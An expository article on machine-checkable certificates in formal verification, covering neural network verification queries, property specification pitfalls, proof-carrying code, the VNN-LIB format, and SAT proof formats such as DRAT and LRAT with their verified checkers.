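# Machine-checkable certificates for properties of neural networks and AI behaviour

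## What a certificate proves and who has to be trusted

A certificate is a record that lets a small program confirm a claim without repeating the search that settled it. Computer scientists use certificates when a large and fallible program produces an answer that nobody can check by inspection. A program called a solver tries to settle a claim, such as "no input between −1 and 1 makes this network's output exceed 0.25", and writes the certificate. A second program, the checker, reads the claim and the certificate and then accepts or rejects the certificate. Nobody has to trust the solver, so it can be as complicated as its programmers like, but the checker should be simple enough for people to trust.

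Neural network verifiers are programs that try to prove facts about how a network behaves. They are complex and have bugs of their own. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates to one verifier, Marabou. To their knowledge, no earlier neural network verifier could give a proof when it answered that no error exists.

The idea is much older than neural networks. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) explains it by asking whether a graph's vertices can be coloured red and green so that every edge joins a red vertex to a green one. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, which tells the user very little. A certifying program also returns the colouring if the answer is yes, or a closed loop with an odd number of edges if the answer is no. Colours must alternate around a loop, so an odd loop would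 force its first vertex to be both red and green. To verify a "no" answer, the checker only has to confirm that the edges exist, form a closed loop and are odd in number. The user doesn't need the theorem that every graph that can't be coloured this way contains such a loop. That theorem matters to whoever writes the solver, because it guarantees that there is always something to return.

McConnell and colleagues trace result checking back to al-Khwarizmi, whose book on algebra described a partial test of multiplication that schools later taught as casting out nines. The test reduces each number to a single digit by repeatedly adding its digits. It then multiplies the digits for the two factors, reduces the result in the same way, and compares it with the digit for the product. For 12 × 13 = 156, the factors reduce to 3 and 4, their product 12 reduces to 3, and so does 156. But the wrong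 answer 165 also reduces to 3, so it passes. The test is therefore not sound, because a sound method never declares a false claim proved.

A complete method settles every question of its class, given enough time and memory. Soundness and completeness are independent. For example, a program that rejects everything is sound but not complete. A checker needs soundness above all. If it rejects a good certificate, the user loses a result but does not believe anything false. A rejection also does not refute the claim, since the solver may have found the right answer but written a faulty certificate. Completeness matters more in the solver, whose mistakes can waste the user's time but cannot mislead anyone if the checker is sound.

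### The verification query

A feed-forward ReLU network passes numbers through a sequence of layers in one direction. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called its bias, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The output layer does the same but without the ReLU. A neuron is active if the input to its ReLU is at least 0, in which case it outputs that number unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. A neuron's phase is whether it is active or inactive. If the phase of every neuron is fixed, the network becomes a linear function of its input plus a constant, which is much easier to reason about.

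A property restricts what the network may output on a stated set of inputs. To prove a property, a verifier searches for a counterexample. It combines the constraints that describe the network, the constraints on the input, and the negation of the property into a verification query, then checks whether any assignment of numbers satisfies all of them. If one does, the query is satisfiable and the assignment is a counterexample. Otherwise, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds.

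The following network, the example network from here on, is small enough to check by hand. It has one input x, two hidden neurons h1 and h2, and one output y. The property is y ≤ 0.25, and the query consists of these constraints:

- the network: h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x), y = h1 − h2
- the input: −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- the negated property: y > 0.25

(Software for linear constraints usually works with ≥ and not with >, so a real tool would ask for y ≥ 0.25. That is a slightly harder test for the network to pass, and this network passes it too.)

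A person sees at once that both neurons compute the same number, so y is always 0 and the property is true. A program that bounds each neuron separately misses this because it ignores that h1 and h2 depend on the same x. It correctly computes that h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1, and that their difference therefore lies between −1 and 1.

Checking each combination of phases recovers that fact. If both neurons are active, y = x − x = 0. If both are inactive, y = 0 − 0 = 0. Both results contradict y > 0.25. In the other two cases, one neuron is active and the other inactive, which would require both x ≥ 0 and x < 0. All four cases end in a contradiction, so together they prove that y > 0.25 is impossible. Each case involves only linear constraints, so a short list of multipliers, called a Farkas certificate, is enough to show the contradiction.

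### Why "no violation exists" is the harder claim to prove

Suppose an engineer had written the property as y ≤ −0.25, which is false for the example network. The single input x = 0.5 is then a certificate that the property fails, because running the network on it gives h1 = 0.5, h2 = 0.5 and y = 0, which is greater than −0.25. The certificate is valid however the solver found 0.5, even if it did so by luck or through a bug.

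No single input can do the same for the true property y ≤ 0.25. Someone could run a million inputs, get 0 every time, and still have infinitely many left to check. Philipp (2026) writes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that when a solver reports that a query is unsatisfiable, "there is nothing to inspect", and a wrong answer of this kind gives false assurance where assurance matters most. This is a practical concern for neural networks because, as Isac and colleagues point out, verifiers repeatedly manipulate large systems of equations in floating-point arithmetic, and the rounding errors can lead to a false claim of safety.

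Complexity theory makes the difference between the two answers precise. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, meaning one whose length and checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For verification, "yes" means that a violation exists. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

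Katz and colleagues announced in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The result is right, but the proof had gaps. To show that the problem is in NP, they proposed guessing a violating input and running the network on it. But an input is a list of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, and nobody had shown that a violating input with a short description always exists. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, instead guessed each neuron's phase (active or inactive), which takes one bit per neuron. With the phases fixed, the query is a linear program, a system of linear constraints that known algorithms solve in polynomial time.

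In the journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) also closed the original gap. Any solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution of limited size, so if any input violates the property, there is a violating input with a short description. Their argument also implies that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound, because the number of phase patterns to try is then bounded too. The difficulty therefore comes from the phases rather than from the continuum of possible inputs.

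For the other half of the result, Sälzer and Lange showed how to turn a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for n variables makes every clause in a list true, where a typical clause is "A or not B or C".

1. Give each variable an input between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true.
2. For each input x, add two neurons, ReLU(1/2 − x) and ReLU(x − 1/2). Their sum is the distance of x from 1/2. It is at most 1/2 and reaches that value only when x is exactly 0 or exactly 1.
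3. For each clause, add one neuron that outputs 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false. For "A or not B or C" this is ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c), which simplifies to ReLU(b − a − c).
4. Let the output be the sum of the neurons from step 2 minus the sum of the neurons from step 3.

The output is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. So the property "the output stays below n/2" holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and a verifier that can decide whether the property holds can also decide whether the puzzle has a solution. This network has only one hidden layer and one output, so restricting engineers to shallow networks would not remove the difficulty.

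The class coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has a short certificate. Isac and colleagues note that, because of NP-completeness, NP and coNP would be the same class if every true property of every ReLU network had a short certificate that a checker could confirm quickly. Whether the two classes are the same is a major open problem, and most complexity theorists expect that they are not. If they are right, some true properties have no short certificate in any format.

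This is a statement about the worst case, and particular proofs can be much smaller. The example network needs at most four cases. At the other extreme, a network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2^300 phase patterns, about 2 × 10^90, and no disk could hold a proof that treats each one separately. Real proofs fall in between, because a solver can often rule out many patterns with one argument. McConnell and colleagues mention a success with another NP-hard problem, the travelling salesman. Applegate and colleagues certified that a tour through 85,900 cities was the shortest possible by splitting the set of all tours into parts and proving a lower bound on the length of the tours in each part.

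Proof length is still the main practical burden for neural networks. Marabou's proof of an unsatisfiable query is a tree of cases, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that storing the whole tree may take a lot of memory even for small networks, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports proofs about ten times smaller on several benchmarks, after a procedure removed intermediate results that the final contradictions didn't use. That reduction is useful, but a few extra neurons can cancel it out when growth is exponential. Each step of a long proof is simple to check, but the checker still has to check every step.

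### Proof-carrying code and the trusted base

The clearest software forerunner of these certificates comes from operating systems. Programs run faster inside the kernel, the core of the system, but a faulty program there can corrupt everything else. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed that the supplier of such a program attach a proof of its safety, which the kernel checks before running the program. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) set out the general method.

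The consumer of the code first publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The producer writes the program in whatever way is fastest, even by hand in assembly language. The producer and the consumer then each compute, from the program, a logical formula whose truth implies that the program obeys the policy. The consumer computes it independently to be sure that the proof is about this program. The producer has to find a proof of the formula, but only once. If the consumer's small validator accepts the proof, the program can run any number of times with no further checks.

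Necula contrasts this with a cryptographic signature, which establishes who supplied the code but not that the code is safe, since even reputable people make mistakes. A proof can be checked without trusting the supplier. If somebody tampers with the program or the proof, the validator will usually reject the result, and if it accepts, the altered program is still safe. "Safe" here means only that the program obeys the policy. In Necula's main example, the program adds up the integers in a list and the policy concerns memory and data types, so a program that always returned 0 could also obey it.

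Desmartin, Isac and colleagues apply the same principle to neural networks in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. They think proving a mature verifier correct line by line would be nearly infeasible, so it makes more sense to check each of its results. Ideally, the checker is much simpler than the verifier and has a formal proof of its own correctness.

Every certificate still depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to mean what it appears to mean. In proof-carrying code, the trusted base comprises the logic, the formal definition of safety and the checker. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system in which these take fewer than 2,700 lines of code. For a neural network, the trusted base also includes whatever turns the network and the property into constraints. If a conversion program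 misreads one weight, the solver may produce a valid proof about a slightly different network, and the checker will correctly accept it.

Even routine code in the trusted base needs checking. Philipp, who had AI agents build checkers for several kinds of solver, reports that his project found soundness defects in five solvers and three proof checkers. In one of his own checkers, testers deliberately swapped the commands that end the program on success and on failure. The altered version still passed formal verification, even though it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate. The checking logic was correct, but the proof of correctness did not cover the step that reported the verdict. Philipp extended the proof to that step.

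Philipp's list of what must still be trusted includes a proof assistant, compilers, the programs that read input files, and human review of the specification. Human review is the hardest of these to reduce. His system prevents the agents from altering a specification after review, but he acknowledges that this also protects a wrong specification. If an engineer types y ≤ 25 where the requirement was y ≤ 0.25, the solver will prove the wrong bound and the checker will accept the proof, with both programs working correctly.

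## Writing the property as a formula

Requirements usually start as sentences, and somebody has to turn each sentence into a formula before a solver can work on it. The formula has two parts. The input condition describes the inputs that the requirement is about, and the output condition describes what the network must do on them. If f is the network, the property is:

for every x, if x meets the input condition, then f(x) meets the output condition.

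For the example network, the input condition is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the output condition is y ≤ 0.25.

The solver receives the input condition together with the negated output condition, y > 0.25, because an input that meets both is a counterexample.

Engineers who write queries by hand have to negate the output condition themselves, and forgetting to do so can make a false property look proved. The example network violates y ≤ −0.25 on every input, because y is always 0. If an engineer submits y ≤ −0.25 instead of its negation, y > −0.25, no input satisfies the query. The solver correctly answers "unsatisfiable", a checker accepts the certificate, and the engineer wrongly concludes that the property holds.

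### Local robustness

Nobody has a formula for "this picture shows a 7". Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that writing one by hand would be no easier than programming the classifier directly. Most verification work on classifiers therefore checks local robustness, which means that small changes to a given image do not change the label the classifier assigns to it.

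A classifier gives every label j a score F(x)[j] and picks the label with the highest score. Suppose it gives image x the label i. The network is robust at x within a distance ε if:

for every image x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε, and for every label j other than i, F(x′)[i] > F(x′)[j].

The query is the negation of this property, which is that some x′ within the same distance gives another label a score at least as high as i's. With ten digits there are nine other labels, so the query contains an "or" with nine branches. A user can instead run nine separate queries, all of which must be unsatisfiable for the property to hold.

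The user chooses ε, and the answer can depend heavily on it. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested five input points of one network at several values of ε. For one of these points, they found a violating input within 0.05 and proved that none exists within 0.025. They expect acceptable values of ε to differ from point to point.

Local robustness compares the network's output on the original image only with its outputs on neighbouring images. If the network misclassifies the original image, the property can still hold, and it then guarantees that the network gives all the neighbouring images the same wrong label.

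### An aircraft collision-avoidance rule

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It regularly gives its own aircraft one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The original controller looks up its advice in tables. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), these need over 2 GB, which is too much for older aircraft electronics. Researchers approximated the tables with 45 small networks that take about 3 MB in total, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, 300 ReLU neurons and five outputs, one score for each advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

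One of the rules that Katz and colleagues tested says that if another aircraft, the intruder, is directly ahead and moving towards the own aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Their input condition is:

- distance to the intruder: between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- direction of the intruder: between −0.06 and 0.06 radians from straight ahead, or about 3.4 degrees to either side
- heading of the intruder relative to the own aircraft: at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly opposite
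- speed of the own aircraft: at least 980 feet per second
- speed of the intruder: at least 960 feet per second

Let y0 be the score for "clear of conflict" and y1 to y4 the other scores. The output condition is that y0 is not the lowest score, which means at least one of the others is smaller. Its negation is y0 ≤ y1, y0 ≤ y2, y0 ≤ y3 and y0 ≤ y4, a list of linear constraints with no "or".

Katz and colleagues proved the rule for 42 networks in about eight hours of computing. They left out the three networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remained before the loss of vertical separation. The choice of networks is therefore part of the property, although it doesn't appear in the inequalities.

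The heading condition is also narrower than the sentence, because it covers intruders that deviate slightly to one side of a head-on course but not those that deviate to the other. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder with a heading of −3.12 is within about 0.02 radians of flying in exactly the opposite direction, but the formula excludes it because −3.12 is less than 3.10.

Another rule said that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. In that case the requirement was wrong. A different counterexample showed a network disagreeing with the original lookup table, so the network needed retraining. The solver's output looks the same in both cases, so a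 person has to decide whether the requirement or the network is wrong.

Each of these rules concerns a single advisory. A proof that the aircraft never collide must also cover their motion over time, which needs other kinds of certificate.

### Properties that compare two runs

Some requirements can't be violated by any single input. For example, a bank may require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score. This is a monotonicity property:

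for all x and x′ that agree in everything except income, if income(x) ≤ income(x′), then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

The query contains two copies of the network with the same weights, one running on x and the other on x′, and the constraint f(x) > f(x′), so a counterexample is a pair of applicants.

A simple fairness property has the same form. Suppose the bank grants a loan when the score is at least 0, and x and x′ agree in everything except sex. The solver searches for a pair with f(x) ≥ 0 and f(x′) < 0. This query also covers the opposite case, because the solver can swap the two applicants. A proof that no such pair exists rules out direct use of the applicant's sex in the decision, but the network could still use a postcode or job title that correlates with sex. People disagree about which formula expresses fairness, if any single one does.

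Two-run properties take a lot of computation to verify. Katz and colleagues used two copies of the network to express global robustness, which requires any two nearby inputs to get similar scores. They verified the property only on small networks. The second copy doubles the number of ReLU neurons, which raises the number of phase patterns in the example network from 4 to 16. The inputs are also no longer restricted to a small region around one point.

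### ONNX and VNN-LIB

Early verifiers each had their own input format. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, warned that the choice of format could greatly limit which verifiers a person could run. Most tools now take an ONNX file, which stores the network as a graph of operations with its weights, and a VNN-LIB file, which contains the query. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) proposed VNN-LIB as a standard so that researchers could share benchmarks and reproduce each other's results.

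The current version is 2.0, which Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced in December 2025. After a line with the version number, the query for the example network looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.25))
```

The solver has to decide whether some input makes all the assertions true. The file does not mark the last assertion as a negated output condition, so a missing negation is easy to overlook.

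In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) describe two flaws in version 1.0 of the standard. It had no formal grammar, so solvers implemented incompatible variants. It also didn't define exactly what mathematical problem a query poses, so nobody could say precisely what a certificate for the query proves. Version 2.0 adds a formal grammar and an exact definition, and its designers formalised the whole standard in the proof assistant Agda.

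Version 1.0 also allowed only one network with one input and one output. To compare two runs, users had to merge two copies of the network into a single ONNX file. Solvers then couldn't reuse results about one copy for the other, and the file they verified was not the file the user would deploy. In version 2.0, a second declaration can contain `(equal-to f)` to specify that both runs use the same model.

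Networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, but many solvers treat them as functions on exact real numbers. Version 2.0 allows this only if the author of the query writes `real`, as in the example, and so accepts that rounding may make the answer wrong. An author who wants rounding taken into account writes a type such as `float32`.

One part is still missing. ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute, and a working group set up in 2024 to define a subset had announced no release date when Roy and colleagues wrote. They therefore list what any network format must define, including the function that each model computes, and build VNN-LIB on that list. The meaning of a query is exact once somebody fills in the list for a particular version of ONNX. (Errors in exporting a trained network to ONNX are a separate problem.)

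Adoption is under way but incomplete. The 2026 tutorial of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, covers both versions.

### One property for a solver and a theorem prover

A fact about a network is often only one step in an argument about a larger system. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, give the example of a car on a straight road in a crosswind. They want to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind changes by at most 1 per time step and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25. A network reads the current and previous sensor values, a and b, and outputs a change in velocity. The argument splits into two claims:

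1. If a and b both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, then f(a, b) + 2a − b lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25.
2. Any controller that satisfies claim 1 keeps the car on the road.

A neural network solver is suited to claim 1. Claim 2 needs a proof by induction over time, which people write in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks each step. If someone copies the property between the two tools by hand, the versions may differ. Daggitt and colleagues avoid this with Vehicle, a language in which the engineer writes the property once, in the form "for every x, if the input is safe, then the output is safe". Vehicle translates it into queries for the solver Marabou and into code for any of the provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. It can also use the property to train the network.

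The prover does not check claim 1, but takes it as an axiom in Rocq and Imandra and as an assumption in Isabelle/HOL. The prover therefore "must trust Vehicle and the neural solvers", as Daggitt and colleagues write. A bug in Marabou could introduce a false axiom, and the prover would still accept everything that followed from it. Daggitt and colleagues expect that certificates from solvers could close this gap, but Vehicle doesn't yet import them. They argue that loading the network into the prover and verifying it there isn't practical, because earlier attempts supported only three kinds of operation and had trouble with larger networks.

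Their larger example is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. The property requires that the drug already in the blood plus the peak from the new dose stays below a safe limit. They trained a network and verified it to show that a network can meet the property. The property only covers overdose, so a network that always gave a dose of zero would also satisfy it.

### How a formula goes wrong

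An empty input region makes every property vacuously true, because no input can violate it. Suppose an engineer swaps the bounds for the example network and writes x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −1. No x satisfies both, so the solver can prove y ≤ 0.25, y > 100 or anything else. The Farkas certificate adds x ≥ 1 to −x ≥ 1 and gets 0 ≥ 2, which is a valid contradiction that doesn't involve the network.

Deleting the negated output condition and running the solver again tests for this. The query should now be satisfiable, and the input that the solver returns is a certificate that the region isn't empty. The constraints that describe the network should stay in the query, because VNN-LIB 2.0 also allows conditions on hidden neurons. In the example network, no input meets the condition "h1 is active and h2 is inactive", even though it looks reasonable.

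Mistakes in units or normalisation are harder to see, because the region isn't empty. Suppose a network takes ages divided by 100 as input, but the property is written as 18 ≤ age ≤ 89. The solver's result then applies to patients aged 1,800 to 8,900 years. VNN-LIB's type checker can't catch these mistakes, because it treats 1,500 feet and 1,500 metres as the same number. *Vehicle* (2024) uses the term "embedding gap" for the general problem of connecting quantities that people understand to the numbers that a network receives.

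Testing the formula on cases just inside and just outside each intended limit can reveal these mistakes. The cases should start in physical units and pass through the same preprocessing code as real inputs. For example, a rule meant to cover distances from 1,500 to 1,800 metres should include an encounter at 1,700 metres. If the network works in feet, preprocessing converts that distance to 5,577, and the condition 1500 ≤ distance ≤ 1800 wrongly excludes it.

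A region can also be correct but too small to matter. One ACAS Xu rule requires a "strong right" advisory when an intruder closes in from the left at short range. The formula that Katz and colleagues proved allows the intruder's heading to vary by only 0.005 radians, about 0.3 degrees.

Local robustness often has this problem. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls the use of small neighbourhoods around known examples "extremely overfitted". The test is to count how many inputs that weren't used to write the property fall inside the region. When Geng and colleagues did this for handwritten digits, the neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images. Larger neighbourhoods wouldn't have helped. Test images can be much further from the nearest training image than inputs that fool the network, so a region large enough to include the test images would include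 those inputs too.

Geng and colleagues describe the region by a pattern of active and inactive neurons that images of one digit tend to share. Verified patterns covered up to 84% of the test images, but patterns that cover more images also match more images of the wrong digit. The loosest pattern for the digit 0 matched 967 of the 980 zeros in the test set and 20 images of other digits, while a stricter one matched 775 zeros and one image of another digit. If a solver proves that the network labels everything matching the stricter pattern as 0, it also proves that the network mislabels that one image.

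## Producing proofs by clause learning

Once an engineer has written the query, a solver has to search for a violation and, if there is none, record why. A well-developed method for doing both comes from propositional logic, where every variable is either true or false. Programs called SAT solvers decide whether some assignment of these values satisfies a formula. (A neuron's phase also has only two values, so neural network verifiers can learn clauses about phases in a similar way.)

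A SAT solver reads the formula as a list of clauses, all of which must be true. Each clause is a disjunction of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. This formula has four clauses:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or c
4. not a or not c

No assignment satisfies it. If a is false, clauses 1 and 2 require b to be both true and false. If a is true, clauses 3 and 4 require the same of c.

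### One run of the solver

Clause learning finds this contradiction in six steps.

1. Decide: the solver picks a variable and guesses its value. Here it guesses that a is false.
2. Propagate: if all literals of a clause except one are false, the remaining literal must be true. Clause 1 therefore forces b to be true.
3. Reach a conflict: both literals of clause 2 are now false.
4. Analyse the conflict: the solver starts from the false clause and combines it with the clause that forced b. In clauses 1 and 2, "b" and "not b" cancel out, which leaves "a".
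5. Learn: the solver adds "a" to the formula as clause 5.
6. Jump back: the solver undoes its guesses to the earliest point at which the new clause forces a value. Clause 5 has only one literal, so it forces a value without any guesses, and the solver undoes them all.

The solver then propagates again. Clause 5 forces a to be true and clause 3 forces c to be true, which makes both literals of clause 4 false. This time the solver has no guess to undo, so the formula itself is contradictory. The solver learns the empty clause, which no assignment can make true because it has no literals.

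Jumping back can undo several guesses. Suppose the solver had guessed values for 20 unrelated variables before it guessed a. The conflict doesn't depend on them, so the solver learns "a" and undoes all 21 guesses. A simpler search that only reverses its latest guess could hit the same conflict once for every combination of the 20 values, or about a million times.

### The run as a proof

The cancellation in step 4 is an inference rule called resolution. From "x or A" and "not x or B", it derives "A or B". The rule is valid because A must be true if x is false, and B must be true if x is true. The whole run takes three resolution steps:

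- clauses 1 and 2 give "a"
- clauses 3 and 4 give "not a"
- "a" and "not a" give the empty clause

According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), resolution proofs were the first certificates from SAT solvers that another program could check. They are fast to check but can be very large, because one learned clause may need many resolution steps. The 2013 SAT Competition warned entrants that resolution proofs might exceed its 100 GB limit.

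The solver can leave out the resolution steps and write down only the clauses that it learned. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 stand for a, b and c, a minus sign stands for "not", and a 0 ends each clause, the complete proof file is:

```
1 0
0
```

The first line is the clause "a" and the second is the empty clause.

To test a learned clause, the checker assumes that all its literals are false and propagates until it reaches a conflict. A clause that passes this test has the property that Iser and Schreiber (2025), in *Practical SAT Solving*, call reverse unit propagation (RUP). For the clause "a", the checker assumes that a is false, derives b from clause 1 and finds that clause 2 is false. This shows that no assignment can satisfy the formula and make a false, so the clause follows from the formula. The empty clause has no literals, so the checker assumes nothing. It derives a from the clause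 it has just added, then c from clause 3, and finds that clause 4 is false.

This test is sound but does not recognise every consequence. If the proof file contained only the second line, the checker would reject it, even though the formula is unsatisfiable. None of the four original clauses has just one literal, so propagation could not start without the learned clause "a".

### What DRAT adds

SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014) records that every entrant who had to supply proofs in 2013 chose a format based on RUP. In 2014 the organisers accepted only DRAT, which extends RUP.

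The first is deletion, the D in the name. Solvers discard learned clauses that are no longer useful, because every extra clause slows propagation. If the proof file records these deletions, the checker can discard the same clauses. Removing a constraint can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, so deletion is always safe. It also saves a lot of memory. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, examined a 491 GB proof in which at most 0.20% of the added clauses were in use at any one time.

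The second is a weaker condition for adding a clause, called RAT (resolution asymmetric tautology). A RAT clause may rule out some of the formula's solutions, so it does not have to follow from the formula. But it never rules out all of them, which is enough for a proof that no solution exists. For example, a proof may add the clause "a" to the formula "a or b". This excludes the solution in which only b is true. But no clause contains "not a", so setting a to true cannot make any clause false, and at least one solution remains.

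In general, the proof specifies one literal x of the new clause C. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) defines the following test. For every clause D that contains "not x", the checker removes "not x" from D, joins the remaining literals to C, and applies the RUP test to the result. If every result passes, the proof may add C.

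This is safe because any assignment that satisfies the formula but not C can be changed to satisfy both by making x true. All literals of C are false under such an assignment, including x, so changing x to true makes C true. The change could only make a clause D false if D contains "not x". But the joined clause passed the RUP test, so it was true before the change. Since all literals of C were false, some literal of D other than "not x" must have been true, and it still is.

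The argument works only if x can be changed independently. If x stands for an arithmetic fact such as y > 0, changing it may contradict other facts about y. Philipp therefore excludes RAT steps from his certificate format for solvers that combine logic with arithmetic.

### Why LRAT includes hints

A DRAT checker has to find out for itself which clauses lead to the conflict, and a large proof can have millions of candidates. LRAT numbers the clauses and lists the ones to use, in order. With a deletion included, the example becomes:

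```
5 1 0 1 2 0
5 d 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds "a" as clause 5. The numbers after the first 0 are the hints, which list the clauses for the checker to use in order, here 1 and then 2. The second line deletes clauses 1 and 2, which are no longer needed because both are true whenever a is true. The third adds the empty clause as clause 6, with clauses 5, 3 and 4 as hints. The checker follows the hints without searching, and confirms that each hinted clause forces a value, except the last, which must be false.

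*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that adding hints to a 175-terabyte proof increased its size to 389 terabytes. Producing hints also used to require a separate program, which repeated the propagation to find which clauses the solver had used, even though the solver has this information when it learns a clause. In *Faster LRAT Checking Than Solving with CaDiCaL* (2023), Pollitt, Fleury and Biere changed the solver CaDiCaL to write LRAT directly for all its procedures, which substantially reduced the total time for producing and checking a proof.

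### What a verified checker guarantees

Even a simple proof checker can have bugs. Philipp found that the checker lrat-check accepts an empty clause with no hints. It therefore accepted a proof that (a or b) and (not a or b) cannot both be true, although both are true whenever b is true. Another checker, drat-trim, reads a number with a leading zero as octal, so it takes −010 to mean −8. This led it to accept a proof that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable.

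A formally verified checker comes with a computer-checked proof that rules out such errors in the part of the checker it covers. Philipp's theorem is that if his checker accepts, then the bytes of the input file encode a formula that no assignment satisfies. This holds whatever the certificate contains, so a damaged or malicious certificate can cause a rejection but cannot make a false claim pass. Szeider tested a similar guarantee by corrupting certificates in 13 ways, including changing a digit, swapping two parts and cutting off the end. The checker rejected all of them.

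Verified checkers differ in how much of the program their proofs cover. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), which introduced LRAT, describes a checker written in the language of the theorem prover ACL2, with a proof about that code. The proof in Lammich's *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* extends to the LLVM code from which a compiler generates machine instructions. The proof for cake_lpr covers the machine code itself, so its users don't have to trust a compiler. Philipp's checker still relies on the Rust compiler.

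None of these proofs shows that the formula expresses the intended question. A user can establish this by generating the formula inside a theorem prover and proving there that it does. Szeider did this for five mathematical problems in the prover Lean. His tool also turns each accepted certificate into a Lean theorem that other proofs can use. On a 276 MB certificate, the tool took about 15 times as much processor time as Lammich's checker, and it adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base.

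### Very large proofs

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two parts so that neither part contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². Heule and colleagues showed that such a split exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825. Anyone can check a split of the first 7,824 numbers in a second, but the proof that no split exists for 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes in the DRAT format.

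Heule and colleagues divided the problem into a million cases by fixing the values of some variables. The proof has three parts:

- a justification for every change they made to the original formula
- a proof for each case that it has no solution
- a proof that the cases together cover every possibility

One change in the first part put the number 2,520 on the first side of the split. This does not follow from the formula, but swapping the two sides turns any solution into another solution, so if any solution exists, one exists with 2,520 on the first side. Justifying this step requires a format such as DRAT, which is not limited to logical consequences.

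Solving took about 35,000 CPU hours and checking took about 16,000. The proof was too large to share, so Heule and colleagues published a 68 GB file that describes the cases. Users have to run a solver for about 13,000 CPU hours to regenerate the proof from this file, so it is more like instructions for producing a certificate than a certificate itself. Szeider found in August 2026 that the link to the file no longer worked.

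*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* describes a later check that used a formally verified checker, which the original check did not. Regenerating the proof took 508 CPU days, adding hints took 871, and checking took 2,608, about five times as much as regenerating the proof.

*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) gives an even larger proof. It shows that however the numbers 1 to 161 are coloured with five colours, some equation a + b = c has all three numbers in the same colour, which can be avoided only up to 160. The proof takes up 2.18 petabytes as compressed LRAT, and Heule estimates that it is about ten times as large as the Pythagorean triples proof in the same format.

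Solving took just over 14 CPU years. Converting the proof to LRAT, which adds the hints, took another 20.5, and checking it with a formally verified checker took 15.6. Heule also had to justify treating the five colours as interchangeable, which lets the solver ignore all but one of their 120 orderings. That part of the proof added almost a million clauses but took up only 35 MB. Heule left only one step unverified, the dozen lines of C code that encode the problem as a formula.

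Checking has since become much faster than solving in many cases. In Szeider's measurements, CaDiCaL took 294 minutes to produce a 58.7 GB proof. The unverified lrat-check checked it in 10.8 minutes, about 4% of the solving time, and the verified cake_lpr took 43 minutes, about 15%. Lean can also check the proof while the solver is writing it. Solving and checking together then took 347 minutes, 18% longer than solving alone.

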